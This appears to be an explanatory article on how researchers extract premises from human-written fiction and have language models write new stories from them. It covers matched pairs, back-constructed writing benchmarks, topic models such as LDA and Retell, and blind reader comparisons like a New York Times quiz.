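# Writing literary text with language models from topics extracted from existing passages: methods, quality and originality

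## How a passage becomes a prompt and the prompt a new text

A language model can write a new story from a short description of an existing one. A researcher picks a passage by a human author, called the source passage, and has a model describe what it is about. This description is the premise. A model then writes a new text from the premise without seeing the source passage. The source passage and the new text form a matched pair.

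To compare people and language models on the same writing task, researchers need a written prompt. Published fiction does not come with one, so they infer it from the story.

### What the model does when it writes

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes, for every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one), the probability that this token comes next. Writing is a loop around that calculation. Software draws one token at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. This drawing is called sampling, and it is why the same request yields a different story each time. The probability of a whole text is the product of the steps:

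p(x₁ … xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

The bar means "in view of everything that stands before".

The prompt is the text already in place when sampling begins, and it can only shift the probabilities of what follows. After the words "substance abuse", for example, a character is more likely to be holding a bottle. Many systems also exclude the least likely tokens. Top-k sampling discards all but the k most probable tokens at each step. Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026), in *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, point out that this can make a stylistically new continuation impossible rather than just improbable.

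A base model is trained only to predict the next token in a very large body of human writing, and from this it picks up grammar, coherence and the habits of that writing. If asked for a story, it may continue with more requests, since lists of requests also occur in its training text. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers train it on instructions paired with good responses, and then usually on human preferences. In this second step, people compare responses, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which ones people like, and further training pushes the first model towards responses with high predicted scores. Gains in capability come increasingly from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on that year's International AI Safety Report. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a chosen set of texts, such as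 one author's books.

### From source passage to matched pair

The choice of passages limits what a comparison can show. Klinge and colleagues wanted good human stories, so they took ten winners of a flash fiction competition, each about 500 words long. They chose stories that covered a range of kitsch, meaning work with the outward marks of art that relies on stock emotions and familiar forms. *CASPER in the Machine* (2026), a study of characters in machine fiction, started from 200 stories on Reddit's r/shortstories forum, fifty per genre, all from the previous year. Recent stories are less likely to be in a model's training data. This matters because withholding a story when the model writes does little good if the model memorized it during training.

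To extract the topics, Klinge and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, what each story was about. They told it to answer in fewer than 20 words, leave out anything about style and never use the characters' names. Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues kept more detail in *StoryScope* (2026), where the model could write up to 120 words and had to name at least one character or setting. One of the resulting prompts names Dr. Temperance Brennan, the heroine of Kathy Reichs's crime novels, and a model trained on those novels can infer a lot from the name alone. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025), a study of writing quality, also keeps style in the prompt for its "synthetic mirrors", giving the plot and naming the author to imitate, so they test mimicry as well as invention.

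A reader may also prefer one story of a pair because of its length. Klinge and colleagues asked for roughly the word count of the original, but no more than 450 words, so a 500-word story was paired with a slightly shorter one. Models follow such requests loosely. In *StoryScope*, the average deviation from the target length ranged from 17 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 40 per cent for GPT-5.4.

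To write the new text, the model receives only the premise, the length and perhaps a genre or a note on formatting. Klinge and colleagues used GPT-4o for this step too, without showing it the original. One story per premise is a small sample of what a model might write, and *CASPER in the Machine* collected three per prompt from each of its open-source models. Its corpus contains 4,400 machine stories and 200 human ones.

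Finally, readers or software compare the texts. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful distinction between a text's ideas, meaning what its author decided to say (claims, events, organisation), and its prose, the words used to say it. A premise contains some of the ideas and almost none of the prose. It is less clear how many ideas it must contain before the new text counts as the human author's idea in a machine's words. The paper classifies the StoryScope stories as fully machine-made, ideas included, although each was based on a human plot.

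The process can also start with a model's text and end with a person's. *IdeaLens* (2026) describes a dataset called TwiceTold, for which a model wrote 500-word stories, software extracted an outline of each, and seventeen computer scientists wrote new versions from the outlines. They had to fill in the outlines, as a model would, and their versions averaged 837 words, compared with 502 for the model's.

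### The man on the park bench

Klinge and colleagues demonstrate their method on *That Place Where Unimaginable Things Are Real* by Kelly Railton, a first-place winner in the competition. A man called Tom sits on a park bench with a bottle in the fraying inside pocket of his denim jacket. When the walkers, joggers and cyclists are out of view, he takes it out, sips and winces. He stays like that for hours. In another passage he is drunk in a children's playground, screaming the name Bella, while other parents scoop up their children and hurry off, and he still does not know where Bella is.

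GPT-4o reduced this to nineteen words, which begin "A parent's heartbreaking guilt and despair over a tragic loss" and then give the cause, "negligence and struggle with substance abuse".

By this point, most of what a reader would remember is gone, including the bench, the jacket, the furtive sips and the frightened parents. Tom's uncertainty about the missing child is gone too, since "a tragic loss" sounds settled. The model also added the adjectives "heartbreaking" and "tragic", despite the instruction to leave out style. These steer readers towards a particular feeling, whereas they can interpret Tom's wince in the original as they like.

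The new story opens in a dark room, with a streetlight's orange glow coming through the blinds. The model added this setting, which moves the scene from a public place to a private one. Sam sits slumped in an armchair with a nearly empty whiskey bottle in one hand and a small stuffed lion in the other. The source passage also has a bottle, but the premise mentions only substance abuse, so the model supplied the bottle itself. It also made the parent a father and the lost child a girl, as in the source, though the premise specified neither. Shared details in a matched pair are easy to misread because some come through the premise and others are defaults that the author and the model reached separately.

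Two months have passed since "the accident", another detail the model added. Ellie was five, with golden curls. She begged to play outside, and Sam, who was on the couch after taking pills and drinking bourbon, mumbled "Later". A car struck her and the driver fled. The model kept the negligence and explained how it happened. Tom does not know what became of Bella, but Sam sees Ellie lying in the street.

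In the original playground scene, parents pull their children away from Tom, but in the new story people try to help Sam. A social worker visits, and an old friend leaves pamphlets on recovery programmes. The premise does not include the shame in front of strangers that drives the playground scene, and the new story has hardly any.

The details that did survive in the premise reappear in the generated story almost word for word. The premise has "guilt" and "despair", and in the story "the guilt was always waiting" and Sam lies under "layers of despair". In the last paragraph, though, Sam feels a "flicker of resolve" and thinks he might honour Ellie's memory by trying to change himself. Nothing in the nineteen-word premise suggests this hope, so the model added it rather than taking it from Railton's story, however that story ends.

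Fidelity here means both how much of the source passage survives in the premise and how much of the premise survives in the new text. In this pair the first is low and the second is nearly complete. Klinge and colleagues describe their pairs in one place as "sharing similar events and characters", and in an appendix as keeping topics and character types without being tied to specific events or outcomes. The appendix description is accurate, at least for Tom and Sam. Klinge and colleagues then asked readers to judge which story in each of the ten pairs was kitschier and which they enjoyed more.

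### Tests built backwards

The procedure has three uses. The first is to make matched pairs like this one, and the second is to make training data. *StoryAlign* (2026), which trains reward models for stories, has a model use the titles and abstracts of two existing texts to find a single premise general enough that both could have come from it. The broader practice of inferring an instruction from a finished text is called instruction back-translation.

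The third use is the writing test, and here the backward construction is at its most elaborate. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HoWToBench*, built 1,302 Chinese writing tasks in twelve genres, from fiction and poetry to contracts. They collected texts from literary and writing-guide websites and had GPT-4o sort them by genre, which it did correctly 98.6 per cent of the time by the count of three human experts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded the texts from 1 to 5, and everything below 4 went out. Then Gemini 2.0 Flash worked backwards from what remained:

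(S, T, G) = BackConstruct(R)

R is the human text, T is a theme of at most five words, S is a summary, and G is a list of requirements for traits that matter in the genre. A template combines the pieces into an instruction that asks for a story about T, provides S, and gives an approximate word count.

The three kinds of task differ in how much of this the tested model receives. In open writing, it gets the theme and the summary. Guided writing adds the sheet of requirements. In completion, it gets the human text with up to ten paragraphs removed and must fill the gaps. A judging model then scores the result on content, format and general impression, using the human text as a reference, and combines the scores with explicit weights. The resulting ranking of models correlates at 0.93 with a ranking by human experts. Because that figure compares rankings of nine models, it is much weaker evidence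 that the score of any single story is right.

About a tenth of the reference texts are machine-written, although Feng and colleagues present them as written by experts and free of AI-generated content. As a quality check, they had experts compare each human text with three model responses to the same instruction. In 137 cases, or 10.5 per cent, the experts preferred a model's response, which then replaced the human text as the reference. The comparison was also a little unfair to the human writers, because the models wrote to an instruction that did not exist until the human texts were finished.

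In a second work, *RAVEL*, the same group (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to 1,258 tasks of four types, built from professional texts in Chinese and English. Two types, writing from a brief instruction and writing from an outline, resemble the earlier open and guided tasks. In the third, the model restores masked passages that the narrative depends on. For the fourth, editing, a model drafts a passage, and experts compare it with the professional original and write feedback that would bring it closer to that original. The tested model sees the draft and the feedback but never the original. *RAVEL* again replaces 10.5 per cent of the human references, but this time openly, calling the result a "hybrid optimized reference standard".

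In RAVEL, the tested model runs its own writing process, choosing at each step whether to outline, draft, review or refine. It stops when it gives its own text a score of 8 out of 10 in review, or after fifty steps. Most of the fourteen models did well with detailed instructions but struggled when the instructions were thin and much depended on understanding the context.

### How much the description holds

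"Thin" and "detailed" cover an enormous range. The table sets the length of some descriptions beside the length of the passages they came from.

| What the writing model receives | Where | Length relative to the source passage |
|---|---|---|
| A premise of under 20 words | Klinge and colleagues | about 4% |
| A theme of at most five words and a summary | Feng and colleagues, open writing | about 5% |
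| A 30-word prompt | *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* | roughly 8–15% |
| Theme, summary and requirements | Feng and colleagues, guided writing | about 25% |
| A detailed summary | *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* | 50–75% |
| The passage with paragraphs missing | Feng and colleagues, completion | all but the gaps |

The step beyond the last row is plain rewriting, where the model receives the whole passage. In one dataset that Desai and colleagues use, the lightest edits change a median of 2 per cent of the words.

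The length of a description is only a rough guide to how much of the source reaches the new text. *IdeaLens* comes closer to measuring this, using new texts written from descriptions of 237 human documents at six levels of detail. New texts written from only the type of text and a broad subject kept 30 per cent of the source's items of content. The share rose to 45 per cent with a very high-level topic, 83 per cent with the document's global themes and 98 per cent with a full outline. An unrelated document of the same format and topic shared under 5 per cent. The largest increase was between topic and themes, words that people use almost interchangeably, so two studies can both say that they extracted "the theme" and mean descriptions that carry very different amounts of the original.

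A longer description can also contain more mistakes. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* prints a detailed summary of a family Christmas in which a daughter turns down a trip to Disney World with her father's new family. The summary calls the two younger girls her half-sisters but then mentions "their own father's legacy", which would make them stepsisters. The passage appears to come from Jhumpa Lahiri's story "Year's End", whose narrator is a son. The 30-word version also describes a daughter, so a model that followed either prompt exactly would get the narrator's sex wrong.

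The amount of detail in a prompt determines what a later comparison can measure. Given 30 words on a family Christmas, a model has to invent nearly everything, so a dull result may be due to the invention or the prose. A 180-word prompt supplies most of the content, which leaves mainly the prose to judge. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, a reward model trained on professional writers' edits gave models median scores between 4.8 and 6.6 out of 10 on the short prompts. On the detailed prompts, the newest models of early 2025 reached about 7. Writing students who worked from the same details scored 8.6, so the short prompt accounts for only part of the gap between models and students.

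More detail does not always help, though. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) tested twenty models on a narrative task at five levels of specificity. Average quality changed little, rising from 3.70 to 3.80 by the middle level and falling to 3.64 at the most specific. Feng and colleagues found a stronger pattern within guided writing, where longer inputs went with lower scores (a correlation of −0.44), and concluded that piling up information does not produce good writing. But all ten of their models scored higher on guided than on open writing, by 0.1 to 0.4 points. Both results can be true if long requirement sheets tend to come from long, complicated texts that are hard to match however much the model knows about them. The correlation cannot separate the effect of detail from the difficulty of the task.

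Wording matters as well as quantity. In *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026), a study of how people prompt for stories, prompts with more distinctive vocabulary tended to produce stories with more distinctive vocabulary. The link was weak (a rank correlation of 0.19, or 0.35 when only the first hundred words of each counted), but it is directly relevant to the nineteen words about a parent's guilt. An extraction step that removes names and style removes much of what was distinctive in the source, which may partly explain why the new story is plain.

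## Ways of extracting topics, and what each leaves out

Researchers extracted topics from texts long before they could ask a language model for them. They usually used a topic model, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together in a collection of texts. A topic model produces lists of words with numbers attached, whereas a prompted language model produces a sentence. Both leave out much of a story, though not always the same parts.

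### Topics as lists of words

The best-known topic model is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA). Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003), in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, start from a deliberately simple account of how texts come about. Every topic is a probability distribution over words, and every text is a mixture of topics. An imaginary author first draws a mixture, say 70 per cent sea and 30 per cent law courts. For each word of the text, the author then draws a topic in those proportions and a word from that topic. The probability that the next word is w is therefore

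p(w | θ) = θ₁ p(w | topic 1) + … + θₖ p(w | topic k)

where θ is the mixture and k is the number of topics, which the researcher fixes in advance. Here is a case with invented numbers, two topics and a vocabulary of four words.

| Word | Sea topic | Court topic | A text that is 70% sea, 30% court |
|---|---|---|---|
| ship | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.38 |
| storm | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.24 |
| judge | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.22 |
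| oath | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.16 |

The figure for "ship" is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.38.

In practice nobody knows the topics or the mixtures beforehand. The software has only the texts, and it searches for topics and mixtures that make those texts probable. Suppose a passage consists of the words "ship", "ship", "storm" and "judge". Under the 70/30 mixture its probability is 0.38 × 0.38 × 0.24 × 0.22, or about 0.0076. With the proportions swapped it is about 0.0029, so the search moves towards the sea. The full model also includes a Dirichlet distribution, which gives the probability of each possible mixture before anyone has looked at the text, and it averages over all of them:

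p(w₁ … w_N | α, β) = ∫ p(θ | α) × p(w₁ | θ, β) × … × p(w_N | θ, β) dθ

Here α sets the shape of the Dirichlet distribution and β holds the word probabilities of the topics.

LDA ignores word order, which is called the "bag-of-words" assumption, because it multiplies word probabilities and a product is the same in any order. A detective story would get the same mixture of topics if its chapters were shuffled so that the first page revealed the murderer. The topics also have no names, so a person has to look at "ship, storm" and decide that it means the sea. In a footnote, Blei and colleagues explain that they use the word "topic" to appeal to intuition, and claim only that these variables are useful for representing probabilities over sets of words.

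This works well enough on newspapers, where an article about an election uses the word "election". Fiction is harder because writers learn to show things without naming them, and may convey a dinner only through the clinking of glasses. Lucy, Griffiths and colleagues (2025), in *Tell, Don't Show*, ran LDA with 50 topics on some 23,000 passages from books. The most prominent topic was "n't, know, just, your, get" for passages that the study guide LitCharts lists under "time", and "n't, got, say, man, know" for those that SparkNotes, another study guide, lists under gender. These are mostly words that people use in conversation on any subject. LDA did better on social class, where the list began with "money, work", presumably because characters mention money.

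### Retelling the passage first

Lucy and colleagues' remedy, Retell, is to have a language model tell what each passage shows and then run LDA on the retellings. They ask the model to describe a passage of up to 250 words in one paragraph for a literary scholar, without giving the title or author. Before running LDA, they remove characters' names, which would otherwise produce topics specific to single books. They also remove words that occur in more than a quarter of the retellings or in fewer than five. They use small, cheap models because humanities scholars often cannot afford large ones.

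To test the method, the researchers collected 11,600 passages from 732 books that readers on Goodreads or the two study guides had already labelled, and reduced the labels to 27 general topics. For each set of passages that shared a label, they asked crowdworkers how closely the set's most prominent extracted topic matched the label. The crowdworkers rated Retell's topic "very related" in 60 per cent of cases when the model had described the passages and 59 per cent when it had summarised them. LDA on the original passages reached between 3 and 27 per cent, depending on the number of topics. Prompting the models directly for topic labels, with a simplified version of TopicGPT, reached between 28 and 48 per cent. The small models produced very broad labels; Llama 3.1 8B, for example, labelled a third of all passages "life".

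When the researchers asked for a paraphrase, Retell's score dropped to 50 per cent. An example from *The Pearl*, in which John Steinbeck compares Kino's limbs to those of a crushed bug, suggests why. GPT-4o's paraphrase has "a squashed insect", which is as concrete as the original and as useless to LDA. Google's Gemma 2 2B followed the instruction less exactly and wrote about "the ripple effect of a single, extraordinary event". Its paraphrases did well. Abstraction therefore seems to matter more than brevity. The retellings averaged between 105 and 170 words, not much shorter than the passages, and a description more than half as long as its source can still leave out every image in it.

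The method did worst on hypocrisy, ambition and innocence and best on war, religion and education. A passage about war usually mentions soldiers, but a reader has to infer hypocrisy from the difference between what a character says and does.

Lucy and colleagues then tried Retell on the practical task of finding passages about racial and cultural identity in books taught in American high schools. They took 396 books from the essay questions of the Advanced Placement literature exam and from lists by teachers in schools with mainly Black and Hispanic pupils. Four undergraduates, led by a social psychologist, spent four months coding 1,645 passages. Relevant passages were so rare that the team preselected candidates by keyword. Even so, only 401 mentioned identity in passing and 198 discussed it in any depth.

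LDA on the original passages found one topic relevant to race, "black, people, white, new, american", which made up an average of 8.5 per cent of passages that discussed race and 4.1 per cent of those that only mentioned it. Retell's counterpart, "black, racial, white, community, individuals", separated the two groups better, averaging 10.6 and 3.4 per cent. Retell also found a second topic, about culture and heritage, and a filter that used both recovered more of the relevant passages than LDA's single topic with no loss of precision. Direct labelling was little use because it ranked "Identity" first for passages that discussed race, those that only mentioned it and those that did neither.

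The researchers also read the twenty worst errors in each direction. Some retellings left out what the annotators were looking for, and one did not mention a racist stereotype that the passage describes. Others added details, such as a character's Iranian background, which is correct for the book but appears nowhere in the passage. The model had probably encountered the book, or summaries of it, in training. Memorisation can therefore affect the extraction of a premise as well as the writing of the new story.

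Retell is probably unnecessary with a strong model. In a preliminary test with the full GPT-4o, crowdworkers rated direct labels about as highly as Retell's topics. Retell's extra step did not always improve the results of small models either. Two experienced annotators rated topics for 50 individual passages on a scale from 1 to 3. With Llama, direct labels scored 2.64 for the leading topic and Retell's scored at most 2.40, but Retell scored higher with GPT-4o mini. Retell's clearest advantage is in finding what many passages have in common, so someone who wants a premise for a single story can reasonably ask a model for the topic directly.

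### Writing from topics before prompted models

For some years, the main difficulty in generating a story from a topic was making the story depend on the topic at all. In *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation*, Fan, Lewis and Dauphin (2018) collected 303,358 stories from Reddit's WritingPrompts forum, where some users post premises and others answer with stories. The premises averaged 28 words and the stories 735. People wrote the premises before the stories, so the premises did not have to be extracted. The researchers trained one network to invent a premise and another to turn it into a story, and readers preferred the results to stories generated without a premise 67 per cent of the time.

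However, networks trained on these pairs tended to ignore the premise. The preceding few words help a lot in predicting the next word, whereas a premise such as "The Mage, the Warrior, and the Priest" helps very little with any particular word of the story. A network can therefore do fairly well in training without learning the connection. Fan and colleagues trained one network, froze it and trained a second that had access to the first one's internal states. The first could already produce grammatical sentences, so the second mainly had to learn the link to the premise. In a story for the prompt "Gates of Hell", the first network contributed mostly common words and punctuation, while the second focused on rare words such as "horned" and "robe". The two-network method raised readers' accuracy in matching stories to their prompts by 7 per cent. The premises that the system invented were still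 rather generic, and many began with "the man".

In *Strategies for Structuring Story Generation* (2019), the same three researchers added a plan between the premise and the story. They compared plans made of keywords, compressed sentences and sequences of actions. Readers preferred stories built from the action plans, with the characters named in a separate step.

A topic model can also supply the plan. In *TopNet*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2021) trained a neural relative of LDA on a collection of five-sentence stories, which represented each story as a mixture of 50 topics. A second network learned to predict this mixture from the story's title; titles averaged just over two words. For a new title, the system predicts a mixture and converts it into word probabilities, much as in the LDA formula. A small language model then picks ten words that go together from the hundred most probable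 to form the story's skeleton. A final network writes the story from the title and the skeleton.

For the title "Allergies", the skeleton was "seasonal summer test medication sick symptom pill lunch need happy". In the resulting story, Will sneezes all summer, takes a pill every day, forgets it one morning and resolves to take it with breakfast. The story is complete and arguably has more of a plot than the human-written one with the same title, in which a girl goes to the doctor and gets an antihistamine. Readers found TopNet's stories richer than those from Fan and colleagues' system in 67 per cent of cases, but more faithful to the title in only 52 per cent, which is close to chance.

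The skeleton has no grammar, which causes errors. When Yang and colleagues used the system to expand news summaries, the skeleton for a report on the Fukushima nuclear plant included "beijing", perhaps because the word often occurs in similar news. The resulting article put the plant in "the nearby city of Beijing", north of Tokyo. A topic model shows which words tend to occur together, but not how the things they name are related.

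*Changing the Mind of Transformers for Topically-Controllable Language Generation* (Chang, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that lets the user choose the topics. It reads the text so far and offers ten topics that might come next, each shown as a few related words. After a sentence about skin cancer in Norway and Sweden, LDA's suggestions included "police, prison" and "Icelandic, Iceland", while the new system's included "patients, diagnosis" and "DNA, gene". On average, crowdworkers judged 6.8 of its ten topics both likely to come up and useful for moving the text forward, compared with 5.3 for LDA. Getting the chosen topics into the text was harder. Readers could identify 41 per cent of them in the continuations, but they also reported finding 24 per cent when the model had received no topics. The continuations were only about fifty tokens long, which left little room for up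 to ten topics.

The closest ancestor of the matched pair is probably a method by Zandie and Mahoor (2022), in *Topical language generation using transformers*. They left the language model GPT-2 as it was and adjusted its probabilities at each step:

p(x | text so far, topic t) ∝ exp(S(x) + γ log P(t | x))

S(x) is the language model's score for the token x, P(t | x) measures how strongly the topic model associates x with topic t, and γ sets how strongly the topic affects the choice of token. To imitate a given document, the system extracts the document's topic mixture with LDA and draws a topic from it for every token. This method already turns a source text into a new text on the same subjects, but it carries over only the topic proportions. A document that is half genetics and half law therefore yields a text that switches between the two without reflecting how the document connected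 them.

Prompted models replaced nearly all of these systems, because one assistant can do the work of a separately trained topic model, planner and writer. It can read a passage, put its premise into a sentence and follow that sentence when writing. A sentence also captures a premise better than a word list, since it can include who neglected whom and what came of it. Older systems had trouble keeping a story to its premise, whereas prompted models more or less have the opposite problem and can follow it too closely, as in the park-bench pair, where the new story repeated words from its premise.

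### What a model keeps when it summarises a novel

A twenty-word premise is too short to show what a model treats as important in a story. Longer summaries show this better. *Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) uses 150 out-of-copyright novels and their Wikipedia plot summaries. Nine models each summarised every novel four times, with either the full text or only the title and author, and with or without Wikipedia's guidelines for plot summaries, producing 5,400 summaries. Another model then identified which chapters each sentence in every summary referred to, showing how much space each summary gives to each part of the book.

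The table shows some of the results, averaged over the four kinds of prompt. Order is a correlation that reaches 1 when a summary follows the sequence of the chapters exactly. Position is the average place in the book that a summary's sentences refer to, from 0 at the beginning to 1 at the end.

| Summaries by | Length in tokens | Chapters skipped | Order | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia editors | 990 | 22% | 0.70 | 0.54 |
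| GPT 5.4 | 1,187 | 17% | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 696 | 24% | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 3.5 (9b) | 591 | 45% | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The strongest models cover about as much of a book as people do, and GPT 5.4 covers more. The averages understate how well models do when given the full text. Across all nine models, summaries written from the full text skipped 27 per cent of chapters, while those written from the title alone skipped 42 per cent. The title-only prompts also produced most of the disorder in the summaries. Overall, though, a sentence by a model tended to cover more chapters than a sentence by a person, which suggests that models summarise more generally.

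People spread their sentences fairly evenly over a novel, while most of the models concentrated theirs near the end. The models' preference for endings became stronger when they had the full text and tended to grow with model size, so better models may not fix it. The average shift is modest, since the difference between 0.54 and 0.57 is about one chapter in a novel of average length.

Hicke and colleagues looked for a cause by measuring attention in Qwen 3.5 (9b), the smallest of that family in the study. Attention weights determine how much each part of the earlier text contributes to the next token. In 86 to 95 per cent of cases for *Carmilla*, which has 17 chapters, the chapter with the most attention was one that the sentence described. For *Rookwood*, which has 51, the figure was 25 to 33 per cent. The evidence comes from only four novels and one small model, so it suggests a possible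 cause in long books but hardly establishes one.

The map depends on a model that matched sentences to chapters, and that model scored 80 out of 100 on a standard accuracy measure (F1) when the researchers checked it against human matching for four novels. Because the same model matched both kinds of summary, its errors should partly cancel out, unless machine prose is easier to match. The Wikipedia summaries were written by many editors following house rules, so they show what a group considers worth recording, which may differ from what any one reader takes from a book. Even a summary that touches on every chapter can miss the point of the book. Coverage is probably a minor worry for premises extracted from very short fiction, since a 500-word story has no middle chapters to leave out.

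### Reading what the text does not state

Subtext is meaning that a text implies without stating. Ahuja, Li and Lampinen (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, give the example of *Animal Farm*, George Orwell's attack on Stalinism, which never mentions Stalin or the Soviet Union. They tested whether models could interpret allegories of historical events. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the intended event in 26 to 73 per cent of the stories, depending on what else the prompt contained, such as who had written the story and what sort of person was reading it.

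So the model could often find the hidden meaning, but only if someone gave it background context. This is a problem for premise extraction, where the prompt may contain only the passage, as it does in Retell. A human reader of *Animal Farm* usually knows who Orwell was. Ahuja and colleagues also cite an earlier study, *Reading Subtext* by Subbiah and colleagues (2024), in which models' summaries of short stories missed subtext.

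To test whether a model can write with subtext, Ahuja and colleagues built a game on the rules of *Dixit*. Four players hold cards with strange pictures. One player gives a clue to a card and scores only if some, but not all, of the others guess it, so the clue must be neither obvious nor obscure. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best player overall, gave clues that everyone guessed 59 per cent of the time. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so about 75 per cent of the time. For a picture of a many-headed dragon, GPT-5 offered "Too many heads of department", which is a decent joke but gives the card away.

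The stronger models improved when they knew that they shared a set of stories with one other player. They could then allude to something only that partner would recognise, and they gave 30 to 50 per cent fewer obvious clues. They rarely worked out for themselves that they shared the stories. In the hardest test, a model had to write a story whose hidden meaning some readers would understand and others would not, and even the best model succeeded only 22 per cent of the time. These models date from 2025, and later ones may be subtler. The largest models tended to do better than their smaller versions, though in the picture game GPT-5 was barely ahead of GPT-5-mini. A card game is also quite different from literature. Still, the clues are short and the scoring depends on what other players guess, so the result does not depend on a critic's taste.

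### What a premise cannot carry

Extraction leaves out some things by choice, such as the order of telling. "A parent loses a child through neglect" fits both a story that opens with the accident and one that withholds it until the last line, but the person who writes the prompt could easily specify the order, for example by adding "told backwards". A premise can also include particular details, up to the point where it becomes the story. Short premises lack them because abstraction consists of removing them. *StoryAlign* takes this to its limit by requiring one premise to fit two different texts, which excludes anything that belongs to only one.

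Voice is harder to extract. A premise can call the narrator weary and sardonic, but it does so in the extracting model's own prose, and the writing model has to recreate the voice from those adjectives. Steinbeck's sentence about Kino shows how much a voice depends on the exact words. The paraphrase keeps the insect but not Steinbeck's wording, and the more abstract retelling keeps neither. Only a sample of the source would convey the voice, and then the new text would no longer come from the premise alone.

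Even a long premise cannot keep an implied meaning implicit, because it must either leave the meaning out or state it. If a model's premise for *Animal Farm* says that farm animals overthrow their owner and the pigs take control, it leaves out Stalin, and the new story may be only about pigs. If the premise says that the book is a satire on Stalinism, it keeps the meaning but states it openly, which Orwell avoided. The writing model would then have to make the meaning implicit again. An instruction to leave the theme unstated might help, but the models in the card game had difficulty leaving things unstated.

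## The case that readers' preferences show the texts are good

Authors write literature for readers, so an obvious way to judge a machine's story is to ask people who have read it. When readers aren't told who wrote which version, many choose the machine's. Anyone who still thinks the human version is better has to explain what it does better, if not please readers. Critics' opinions don't settle the matter, because critics are readers too, and they usually know who wrote the text. On this view, a blind test is the fairest way to judge a machine's text, because knowing who wrote it can't influence the readers.

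The argument depends on the claims that readers in blind tests tend to prefer the machine's texts and that they do so because the texts are good. The first claim is mostly true, though by small margins. The second is much harder to establish, because readers can choose a text for other reasons, including a guess about who wrote it.

### The New York Times quiz

More than 86,000 people have taken one such test, a *New York Times* quiz called "Who's a Better Writer: A.I. or Humans?". According to Tures's *Can Human Writers Compete with Humans Using A.I. To Churn Out Material?*, Kevin Roose and Stuart A. Thompson published it on 9 March 2026. Readers saw five pairs of short passages and picked the one they liked better in each pair. According to the Times's one-sentence account of its method, reproduced in Briefly's *Who's a Better Writer*, the AI chose "an existing piece of strong writing"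 and then wrote "its own version using its own voice".

The AI was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and it had access to the human excerpt as it wrote, according to *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. Claude could therefore have reused any part of the excerpt, so these are not matched pairs in the strict sense, where the model is given only a premise.

Claude kept surprisingly little of the original passages. In the excerpt from Cormac McCarthy's *Blood Meridian*, a judge declares that war endures whatever men think of it. Claude wrote about a boy who asks his grandfather why the old church has no roof. It turned Elizabeth Bishop's poem "The Fish" into a scene in which two people bury an owl. Each text kept roughly what would fit in a ten-word premise, an older man's bleak view of the world in the first and an animal past fighting in the second. Claude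 seems to have reduced each passage to its theme without being asked to.

The LessWrong post gives the result for each pair.

| Human passage | Preferred the human | Preferred Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Cormac McCarthy, *Blood Meridian* | 50% | 50% |
| Ursula K. Le Guin, *A Wizard of Earthsea* | 51% | 49% |
| Carl Sagan, *The Demon-Haunted World* | 35% | 65% |
| Hilary Mantel, *Wolf Hall* | 56% | 44% |
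| Elizabeth Bishop, "The Fish" | 52% | 48% |

SmarterX's *The New York Times Pitted AI Against Legendary Authors* gives the figure that spread, which is that 54 per cent of participants preferred the AI passages. Claude's average in the table is 51 per cent. Both figures may be right. The 54 per cent could be the share of people who chose Claude in at least three of the five pairs. If every reader's choices were independent, the table's percentages would imply a share of about 52 per cent. The 54 per cent could also be an early count, since Blockchain News traces it to a post by Roose from the first days of the quiz.

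On either figure, Claude's lead comes from the Sagan pair. Without it, Claude's average drops to just under 48 per cent. The huge number of readers makes the percentages for these five pairs very precise, but it is almost no help in predicting the result for a sixth. If the five are a sample of all the pairs the Times might have used, the uncertainty comes from how much the pairs differ. Claude's share has a standard deviation of 8 points across them, so the standard error of its average is 8/√5, or about 3.6 points. Five other passages could easily have given the human writers a small lead.

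A tie would still be remarkable, because Le Guin and McCarthy are hard to match. Anyone who thinks readers are the judges of literature only needs to show that readers don't reliably prefer the famous author.

The blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026) objects that Claude chose the famous authors' passages, that not all of them are especially good, and that any reader of modern American poetry would probably recognise one at once. Recognition would favour the human author, since a reader who knows and loves "The Fish" is unlikely to vote for the owl. The objection about quality is stronger, as shown by the Sagan pair, the only one in which a clear majority preferred Claude's version. Sagan's excerpt is a rather abstract statement that science is a source of spirituality, while Claude's version marvels that dying stars forged the calcium in our bones. A commenter on LessWrong said this paraphrases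 a much better-known Sagan passage, in which stars made the iron in our blood and the calcium in our teeth. If so, readers were comparing a lesser Sagan passage with a paraphrase of a better one, and sensibly preferred the paraphrase.

### Close readings of the five pairs

The LessWrong post defends the human passages. Its writer, who claims no training in literary analysis, strongly preferred the human text nearly every time. Four friends also took the quiz, and none chose the human passage in all five pairs. The post tries to explain what they missed, but commenters who also read closely disagree with it and with one another.

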